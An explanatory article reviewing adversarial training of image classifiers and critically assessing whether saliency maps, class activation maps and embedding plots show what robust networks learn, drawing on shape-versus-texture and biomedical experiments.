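# Whether saliency maps and feature embeddings reveal what robust networks learn

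## How robust and standard networks are trained, and how their maps and plots are made

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less likely to change their answer when an image is altered in small, deliberately chosen ways. It works, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. To study what such a network has learned that an ordinary one has not, researchers often compare pictures made from a robust network and a standard one. A robust network keeps much of its accuracy under attack, usually because of adversarial training, while a standard network has been trained only on unmodified images. The pictures are either heat maps of the pixels that seem to affect each network's answer or two-dimensional plots of the numbers inside it. The robust network's heat maps tend to look better, showing outlines of objects where the standard network's maps show speckle. Whether they are also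 better evidence of what the network has learned is harder to judge and depends on how each picture is made.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term *adversarial example* for an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest alteration that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits barely readable, but adversarial alterations about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, an early hint that the weakness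 was related to the data as well as to one network's weights.

Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because small changes to many pixels add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of *n* input values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score by ε*mn* by moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign, so the possible rise grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, can move the score as much as switching 96 inputs of average weight from fully off to fully on.

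Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Their one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss (a number that is high when the network gives the correct label little probability) with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images cut one MNIST network's error under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error above 86%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change.

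The version of adversarial training now in general use goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, θ the network's weights, *L* the loss and δ a change to the image from the set *S* of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the loss for a given image and weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

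*S* usually contains all changes up to some size ε, the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on the norm used to measure size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 32 × 32 colour image allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7.

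Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then moves any pixel that exceeds its limit back to the nearest allowed value, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and took seven steps of size 2 for each training image. The network then trains on the attacked image as it would on any other.

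To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images, and got almost the same final loss every time. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out isolated changes that raise the loss further but that no gradient leads to. The one-step attack approximates the maximum much less well. At large budgets, networks trained against it learned to withstand that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

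Two numbers describe the outcome: clean accuracy, on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy, on test images under a stated attack with a stated budget. With standard training, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2%. With adversarial training it had 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, give a more recent set of figures, for a ResNet-50 (a common type of convolutional network) on the same images:

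| Training | Clean | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard, on a "robust dataset" | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The bottom row is from an experiment described below. The 61.6% does not measure progress since 2017, because the attack of Crawford and colleagues had to produce one chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. Robustness also depends on the attack budget. When the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, the robust network fails on most images too.

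Because robust networks lose clean accuracy, a difference between their maps and a standard network's might reflect only that they are worse classifiers. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, included a network with standard training that was deliberately underfitted. On CIFAR-10 it had nearly the same clean accuracy as one of their robust networks (86.8% against 86.3%), but under attack it scored 0% and the robust network scored 44.8%. If the underfitted network's maps resemble the standard network's, lower accuracy does not explain why the robust network's maps differ.

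### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

A saliency map is any image that scores the parts of an input by their supposed importance to a network's output. The simplest kind is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to large image classifiers. Write $S_c(x)$ for the network's score for class *c*. The map is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel:

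$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Although a deep network's score is a complicated function of the pixels, a weighted sum approximates it very close to any one image. The gradient gives the weights, which show how much each pixel counts there. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. The computation takes one backward pass through the network.

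A bright pixel therefore means that a tiny change there would change the score a lot. This sensitivity can differ from importance. For example, a feature may contribute heavily to a score but have a gradient close to zero because the score has already levelled off.

In standard networks, gradient maps look like static with a faint object somewhere in it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful (it reflects what the computation used) and merely ugly. Or the derivative might fluctuate so sharply from point to point that its value at any single image means little. They leaned towards fluctuation, having plotted one pixel's derivatives along a short path of images that no person could tell apart and found large swings. Their remedy averages the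 gradient maps of *n* noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+g_i), \qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye. The maps looked best to them with noise of 10–20% of the image's value range, and hardly changed beyond 50 noisy copies. They also found that adding random noise during training made the maps cleaner, so cleaner maps do not require adversarial training.

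Several further choices affect how gradient values are turned into a picture. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend taking absolute values and capping the most extreme ones at the 99th percentile, since a few outliers can otherwise leave the rest of the map black. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, which sharpens the map. But an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even where the gradient has none, and a black object, whose pixel values are zero, can never be highlighted. Scaling each map to its own brightest pixel hides any difference in overall gradient size between two networks, which is a drawback when comparing them.

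Gradient maps are closely related to the attack used to train robust networks. Zhang and Zhu use the logarithm of the class probability as their score. For the correct class, this is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed, so their map shows the same gradient that PGD follows, up to sign. Training a network to resist steps along this gradient almost certainly changes the map, whatever else the network learns. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, describe the usual result as sparse maps, in which few pixels have large values, and "perceptually aligned" maps, which resemble the object as a person sees it.

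### Class activation maps

The other common family of saliency maps starts near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called its feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Late layers have many coarse feature maps, often 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. A final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages, with a separate set of weights for each class.

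Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that with this ending the order of operations does not matter. One can weight and add the feature maps first and average afterwards. The weighted sum, before averaging, is a grid that shows how much each cell adds to the score, and they called it a class activation map (CAM):

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c\,A^k_{ij}$$

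where $A^k$ is the *k*-th feature map and $w_k^c$ its weight for class *c*.

A network with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that for some image

$$A^1=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},$$

and that the class gives the maps weights of 1 and −1. The network averages first: 4/4 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5, for a score of 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The CAM adds first:

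$$1\cdot A^1-1\cdot A^2=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix}$$

The mean of the four cells is 2/4 = 0.5, which equals the class score. (Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum, so their score is the sum of the cells, but the map is the same.) For this kind of network, the CAM therefore breaks the score down exactly by cell.

The displayed map is often less exact than the computed one, because researchers commonly set negative cells to zero, stretch the remaining values to the full colour range, and smoothly enlarge the grid over the photograph. In the example, the displayed map shows one hot spot at top left and nothing at bottom right, although the bottom-right cell is evidence against the class. Raising the 2 in the second feature map to 6 would lower the score from 0.5 to −0.5 without changing the displayed map. Two networks can therefore produce the same heat map even when only one of them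 assigns the image to the class.

CAM needs the pooling-and-one-layer ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map they average the derivative of the class score over all *Z* cells, then use these averages as weights and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

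ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to keep only the evidence for the class, since negative cells probably belong to other objects in the image. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted those objects too.

In the worked example, raising any cell of the first feature map by one raises that map's average, and so the score, by a quarter. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 1/4 and −1/4. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by four, so the two are the same after rescaling. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this holds for every network with the CAM ending, which includes the standard ResNets. For other endings, averaging the gradients can introduce errors, and Grad-CAM loses CAM's exactness.

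### Embedding plots

An embedding plot shows many images at once but gives no information about individual pixels. The researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand images through the network and records each image's hidden features, which are the numbers in an inner layer, here usually the one just before the class scores. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in that layer, so each image becomes a point in 2,048 dimensions. A method such as t-SNE, UMAP or PHATE then assigns each image a position in two or three dimensions. These methods are broadly designed to keep images with similar hidden features close together. The researcher colours the points by class and looks for clusters, gaps and overlaps. No such method can preserve every distance in the original space, and each has settings that alter the picture, so two plots of the same hidden features may look quite different.

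### Robust and non-robust features

Much of the writing about these pictures borrows its vocabulary from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature very generally, as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

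$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is a robust feature if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can reverse that agreement. For example, a feature whose average agreement with the label is 0.5 is robust if the attacker can lower it only by 0.2, to 0.3. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, to -0.3, the feature points to the wrong class. Standard training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, since both reduce the loss.

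Ilyas and colleagues backed the definitions with two experiments. In one, they attacked each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, but a fresh network trained on it did well on unaltered, correctly labelled test images. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with wrong classes chosen at random, the fresh network reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Whatever the attack added to the images must have been genuinely predictive of the class.

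For the other experiment, the researchers built a "robust dataset". They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's hidden features matched those for a given training image. Standard training on the adjusted images produced a network with considerable robust accuracy, so the images had transferred some of the first network's robustness.

If standard networks rely on real signals that look like noise to people, as this account holds, their noisy gradient maps may be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that forcing a standard network's explanations to look sensible hides features the network uses.

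They allowed in a footnote that adversarial examples might have other causes as well. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues separated attacks on non-robust features from attacks on what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots peculiar to one set of weights. They train four more networks that differ from the original only in their random starting point. If an attack on the original network barely changes the others' average output, it has probably exploited a bug. They measure that change as a fraction of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes, with cut-offs at 1%, 5% and 10%. Of the successful attacks on a standard network at a budget of 1/255, 23.1% fell below the 1% cut-off, 51.4% below the 5% cut-off and 64.3% below the 10% cut-off. At 8/255, only 0.2% fell below the 10% cut-off, so the 2019 account holds up well for standard networks at the usual budget. It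 holds up less well for the robust network, where 9.0% of successful attacks at 8/255 fell below the 1% cut-off and 36.6% below the 10% cut-off.

The robust dataset has fared worse. In the replication (bottom row of the table above), a network trained on it reached 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gives 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on this network at 8/255 exploited non-robust features, which the dataset was supposed to have removed. Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a network extracts from it, so the same image can yield robust features in one network and non-robust ones in another.

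Other recent papers adjust the definitions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data because it needs features whose identity is known in advance. In this data, robust features are strong signals and non-robust ones are weak but more numerous, which the paper describes as an approximation. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) treats the noise-like appearance of non-robust features as a side effect of their brittleness, not as part of the definition. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), non-robust features mislead standard networks even on some test images that no attacker has modified, and robust networks do better on those images.

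### Three claims a picture may support

Researchers who compare a robust network's map or plot with a standard network's may be arguing for any of three claims, and their papers often shift from one claim to another.

The location claim says where in the image the evidence lies, for example that the network's score for "dog" depends on the head and not on the grass. Saliency maps address this claim directly. If the network ends in global average pooling followed by a linear layer, a class activation map (CAM) that keeps its negative values shows exactly how much each feature-map cell contributes to the score.

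The feature claim is about what the network detects at that place. A hot spot on a cat's flank could come from a detector for fur, for the outline of the body, or for a pattern too faint for a person to see. Two networks could therefore respond to exactly the same locations and share no features. The biomedical paper makes this kind of claim when it compares the saliency maps of a robust and a non-robust classifier and finds that the differences match its definitions of robust and non-robust features. Embedding plots provide less direct evidence about features, since they show which images have similar hidden features but not what makes those features similar.

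The robustness claim is about why the network resists attack. Zhang and Zhu observe that robust networks' maps concentrate on contours, infer that these networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and conclude that this "partially explains" their robustness. They also tested the feature claim on separate images with the texture or the shape destroyed. But even a firm result about shape would leave the robustness claim open, because adversarial training could produce both a preference for shape and resistance to attack without either causing the other. Testing the robustness claim requires changing which features a network can use and then measuring its robust accuracy. The robust dataset was an experiment of this type, and its 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 suggests how hard such experiments are to get right.

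## Side-by-side maps and the behavioural tests that followed

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) started the practice of printing a robust network's gradient map next to a standard network's. They were mainly studying the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. They argued that accuracy drops because robust and standard networks learn different features, and they printed the maps to show the difference. Later researchers tried to identify the difference, first with more maps and then by altering images and counting the networks' errors.

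### Maps of digits, photographs and skin lesions

Tsipras and colleagues began with invented data. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right more than 99% of the time. A standard classifier can therefore exceed 99% accuracy by averaging the weak features. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a robust classifier has to rely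 on that feature and can reach only 95% accuracy. On this data, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% or more has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

When a classifier is a weighted sum, its gradient map is its list of weights. Here the standard classifier's map would show small weights spread over 10,000 features, and the robust classifier's would show one large weight. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar when they trained weighted-sum classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the digit, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. They then ran standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone and got a robust classifier without adversarial training. This experiment tested the robustness claim and supported it, though only for a linear classifier and two digits.

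A deep network has no such list of weights, so for deep networks they plotted the gradient of the loss on individual images. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of the ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues had expected as much, since adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes that people ignore too. They called the experiments "only exploratory". (A later section covers more detailed explanations of the clearer gradients.)

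They also ran attacks far beyond the training budget, with an ℓ2 length of 40 on the ImageNet subset, where training had used 1. The images that fooled the robust networks often looked like another class, while those that fooled the standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. This is somewhat better evidence than a single map, because the attack follows the gradient over many steps and still produces a recognisable image. Both kinds of evidence still depend on a person looking at pictures. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports the same clear gradients in networks made robust by other methods, but cautions that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualisations.

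In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to skin cancer. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 photographs of melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. They then made plain gradient maps and maps by Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The robust networks' maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. On one melanoma, the Integrated Gradients map highlighted the areas where the colour varied most, and varied colour is a common sign of melanoma. Margeloiu and colleagues took this as an indication that robust networks may base their diagnoses on robust features.

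They also reported failures. Some of the robust networks' maps highlighted hairs or dark regions of the photograph, and others were noisy. When they trained a robust network a little further on unmodified images, its maps became even sharper, although nothing in that extra training rewards resistance to attack. This fits poorly with the idea that adversarial training is what makes a map clear.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, built such comparisons into a software toolkit. They print class activation maps for a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but draw no conclusion from them. They base their statement that robust networks focus more on "image structure or object shape" on a neighbouring picture of the first-layer filters, which have lost much of their fine detail in the robust network. These filters are 7 × 7 pixels, far too small to detect an object's shape.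 The loss of fine detail could equally well mean that the network relies on shape or on broad patches of colour.

### What a side-by-side figure can hide

The person who makes the figure chooses the examples. Margeloiu and colleagues show maps only for images that the network classified correctly, so their figures don't show what the maps look like when the diagnosis is wrong. They also compare several training budgets and mark the maps they judged most coherent. ℓ2 budgets of 4 and 7 gave the best-looking maps, and noise returned at 9. Maps from a budget chosen for their appearance are poor evidence that robust networks in general produce good-looking maps, though choosing a budget this way is reasonable if such maps are the goal. One remedy is to score many maps by a fixed rule, as a later benchmark of 12 networks did.

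Colour scaling causes a subtler problem by hiding how large the gradients are. Tsipras and colleagues clip each CIFAR-10 or ImageNet gradient at three standard deviations from its mean, then stretch it to fill the range from 0 to 1. Margeloiu and colleagues do much the same with a cap at the 99th percentile. Suppose a standard network's gradient averages 10 on the object and 5 on the background, and a robust network's averages 1 and 0.1. After scaling, the background appears at half the object's brightness in the standard map and a tenth in the robust one, so only the robust network seems to concentrate on the object. This is accurate in relative terms, but the figure doesn't show that the standard network is ten times as sensitive to the object as the robust one.

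Unequal accuracy matters because the two networks may be doing different jobs. The robust ResNet-50 in EasyRobust classifies 65.1% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, where standard ones reach about 76%. Unequal confidence can change a map even when both networks are right. Write $f_k$ for the network's score for class *k*, $p_k$ for the probability it assigns to that class, and *t* for the correct class. With the usual classification loss *L*, the gradient is

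$$-\nabla_x L=(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x f_t-\sum_{k\neq t}\frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x f_k\Big]$$

Other things being equal, the factor in front makes the gradient 400 times smaller at a confidence of 99.9% than at 60%, but scaling the map removes this factor. The scaled map shows a contrast between the correct class and its rivals, with each rival weighted by the probability the network assigns to it. If the main rival to "dog" is "wolf" for one network and "sofa" for the other, their maps can differ even if both networks detect the same features.

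A figure in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* shows gradient maps for a CT slice of a right kidney and for a slightly altered copy. The robust network's map stays on the relevant anatomy in both, while the standard network's map looks like noise and changes markedly. However, each map shows the gradient of the class the network predicts, and the standard network misclassifies the altered slice. Its two maps therefore show gradients for different classes and would probably differ somewhat even if the network's features were stable.

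Most of these figures also come from one trained network of each kind. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods are sensitive to noise in training, so training a second network might have given different maps.

The choice of map can change the comparison. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared standard and robust ResNet-50s using plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. With plain gradients, the robust network's map showed the object and the standard network's showed noise, as is usual. With guided backpropagation, both maps showed the object, and they differed only in fine texture, such as an insect's wing or a dog's hair, which appeared only in the standard network's map. Other researchers doubt that guided backpropagation depends on a network's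 weights at all, but Itazuri and colleagues' own check found that it does. If their check is right, the noise in a standard network's plain gradient map does not mean that the network ignores the object.

### Contours put to the test

Zhang and Zhu, whose maps suggested that robust networks rely on contours, went on to check this without maps. For each of three image sets they trained eleven ResNet-18s. Nine had adversarial training of various kinds and strengths, one had standard training, and one was the underfitted control. (The image sets were CIFAR-10, the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, and Caltech-256, which has larger photographs in 257 categories.)

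The robust networks' SmoothGrad maps, averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image, were sparse and followed outlines, even on photographs with altered textures. For a dog reduced almost to black and white, the robust network's map traced the animal, while the standard network's was still noisy. The underfitted network's plain gradient maps were noisy like the standard network's, so lower accuracy alone does not produce the clean outlines.

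For the behavioural tests, Zhang and Zhu damaged either texture or shape and measured how often each network still gave the right answer:

- Stylising repaints a photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting. This replaces most of the texture and keeps the large outlines.
- Saturating pushes every pixel towards the nearer end of the brightness range. At level 8, a pixel at 60% brightness moves to 83%, and at level 1,024 to almost 100%, which leaves a nearly two-tone image with sharp edges.
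- Patch-shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces at random, which destroys the outline and keeps the texture inside each piece.

The table gives results for some of the networks. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255. The last three columns count only images that the network classified correctly before the change.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Stylised | Saturated (1,024) | Shuffled (4 × 4) |
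|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Caltech-256** | | | | | |
| Standard | 83.32% | 0% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 51.50% |
| Underfitted | 69.04% | 0% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 33.41% |
| Robust, PGD, ε = 1/255 | 79.11% | 1.70% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 35.03% |
| Robust, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.41% | 31.16% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 20.14% |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Standard | 72.02% | 0.01% | 7.25% | 1.93% | 24.87% |
| Underfitted | 60.05% | 0.01% | 7.16% | 2.65% | 23.62% |
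| Robust, PGD, ε = 1/255 | 69.42% | 0.18% | 18.31% | 10.81% | 23.24% |
| Robust, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 54.42% | 14.25% | 18.81% | 33.96% | 16.05% |
| One-step attack, ε = 8/255 | 66.21% | 0.01% | 15.07% | 5.82% | 20.70% |

On stylised images, all nine adversarially trained networks beat the standard one. They scored about 20% to 22.5% on Caltech-256 and mostly 18% to 21% on Tiny ImageNet. The underfitted network did no better than the standard one on Tiny ImageNet and clearly worse on Caltech-256, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the advantage.

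The size of the advantage is less certain, because each network is scored only on the images it classified correctly before stylising. A less accurate network is therefore scored on fewer images, which are probably easier. Multiplying the clean and stylised columns gives the share of all test images that a network recognised both before and after stylising. On Caltech-256, this share is 14.0% for the standard network, 17.5% for the network trained at 1/255 and 13.1% for the one trained at 8/255, so the advantage partly remains at 1/255 but disappears at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained at 8/255 keeps a clear advantage, with 10.2% against 5.2% for the standard network.

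The networks differ much more clearly when saturation is increased. At the highest level, the network trained at 8/255 still classified 51.91% of its Caltech-256 images correctly, against 20.03% for the standard network, and stronger adversarial training generally gave better results. When Zhang and Zhu reduced saturation, moving every pixel towards mid-grey, all the networks lost accuracy to a similar degree. Robust networks therefore handle some large changes to an image well, but not others.

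The shuffling test supports the same conclusion, but the underfitted control accounts for part of the effect. With a 4 × 4 grid on Caltech-256, the standard network scored 51.50% and the robust one 20.14%, a gap of 31 points. The underfitted network scored 18 points below the standard one without any adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, it lost barely one point of a nine-point gap.

Zhang and Zhu got their most lopsided result in an appendix test, where they filtered the Caltech-256 images to keep only coarse patterns (low frequencies) or only fine ones (high frequencies). A robust network scored 71.1% on coarse patterns and 3.6% on fine ones, compared with 15.8% and 16.5% for the standard network. Zhang and Zhu read this as more evidence for shape, since texture is mostly fine and outlines are coarser. But a coarse pattern can also be a patch of sky or the overall colour of a scene, so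 the test shows that robust networks use large-scale information but not whether that information is the object's outline.

These tests support fairly well the claim, drawn from the maps, that robust networks depend less on fine texture. They give much less support to Zhang and Zhu's further suggestion that reliance on shape partly explains robustness. On Caltech-256, raising the training budget from 1/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy under attack from 1.70% to 31.16%, while stylised accuracy fell slightly. The network in the bottom row of the table fits that suggestion even less well. It was trained against the one-step attack and had no measurable resistance to PGD, yet it recognised stylised images about twice as often as the standard network, so whatever helps a network recognise stylised images is evidently not enough to protect it from attack.

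### Shape and texture on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test for a preference for shape, because a network has to tell apart many similar animals, and fur and markings help. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and robust versions of three architectures trained on ImageNet. They used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either cue, an average of 24.56% matched the shape for standard networks and 67.08% for robust networks.

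Chen and colleagues then removed one cue at a time. They tested each pair of networks only on photographs that both had classified correctly, so both were compared on the same images. For ResNet-50, scrambling the patches reduced the standard network's accuracy to 58.04% and the robust one's to 34.46%. On plain silhouettes, the standard network scored 3.95% and the robust one 22.30%. Results for the other two architectures were mostly similar, though some differences between standard and robust networks were small. The robust GoogLeNet scored one point higher than the standard one on black-and-white versions and slightly lower on stylised images (12.54% against 13.74%), contrary to the paper's summary that robust networks did better throughout.

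Itazuri and colleagues trained each ImageNet network several times, which gives a measure of training noise. On stylised images, the standard ResNet-50s scored 6.90% and the robust ones 11.08%, with a spread of about a quarter of a percentage point between runs. The difference is too large to be training noise, though both kinds of network recognise stylised images poorly. The reported accuracy covers all test images, so the objection about image sets does not apply here.

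Two other tests by Itazuri and colleagues fit less well with the idea that robust networks rely on outlines. Reversing the colours, as in a photographic negative, leaves every edge in place, so a network that relied mainly on outlines should have coped well. But the robust ResNet-50s fell from 71.52% to 23.26% accuracy and the standard ones from 75.84% to 32.36%, so the robust networks did worse both in absolute terms and relative to where they started. When the images were blurred, both kinds of network lost accuracy at about the same rate, which is hard to reconcile with the very large advantage that Zhang and Zhu found on coarse patterns. Differences in training may explain this, since Itazuri and colleagues used a one-step attack with a small budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255). The robust networks did outperform the standard ones after repeated median filtering, which removes weak edges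 and keeps strong ones.

Chen and colleagues also labelled each hidden channel (the output of one filter) with the human-named concept whose location in images it matched best. The robust networks had fewer channels that detect whole objects, though one might expect more if they recognised objects by shape in the way people do. The robust GoogLeNet had 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors than the standard one, but 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 40 more sky channels than the standard version.

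To find out how these channels contribute, Chen and colleagues switched them off one at a time and counted the cue-conflict images on which the network's answer changed. In the robust AlexNet, the texture channels mattered about equally for answers based on shape and answers based on texture. So a network can prefer shape in its answers because of hidden features that are not shape detectors. A heat map of pixels would not have revealed this, and it goes against Mao and colleagues' guess that robust networks favour high-level features.

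Cue-conflict tests score which cue wins, so a network that is good at both shape and texture can get the same score as one that is poor at both. The score also leaves out answers that match neither cue, which excluded between 27% and 44% of the images in Chen and colleagues' experiment, depending on the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoid the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour separately and measuring how much people and networks depend on each. They find that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which is the form of small parts rather than the whole outline.

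If so, the common summary that adversarial training shifts networks from texture to shape wrongly assumes that they relied on texture to begin with. The results on silhouettes and shuffled patches still stand, since those tests also remove one cue at a time. But they may reflect a shift from local shape to larger structures, which is close to Itazuri and colleagues' description of robust networks as processing images "at a larger scale". Burgert and colleagues also find that the main cue varies by field, with medical networks relying on colour and remote-sensing networks on texture. Findings from photographs of dogs and cars are therefore a weak guide to what the skin-lesion maps mean.

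### Useful noise in biomedical images

A standard network's map may look like noise even when the map is sound and the network has learned something sensible. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tests this possibility on five sets of small medical images, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and retinal scans. It repeats the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on attacked and relabelled images.

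The fresh networks did far better than chance on unaltered test images, reaching 59.24% accuracy on tissue samples (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Patterns that look like noise to a person therefore carry diagnostic information, at least within one dataset, so noisy maps may be accurate here too.

Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns, which lowered the networks' accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue samples and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. But when the researchers degraded the test images with noise, blur, contrast changes and similar distortions, the robust networks outperformed the standard ones on four of the five sets. On degraded retinal scans, the standard network scored 27.72% and the robust one 60.90%.

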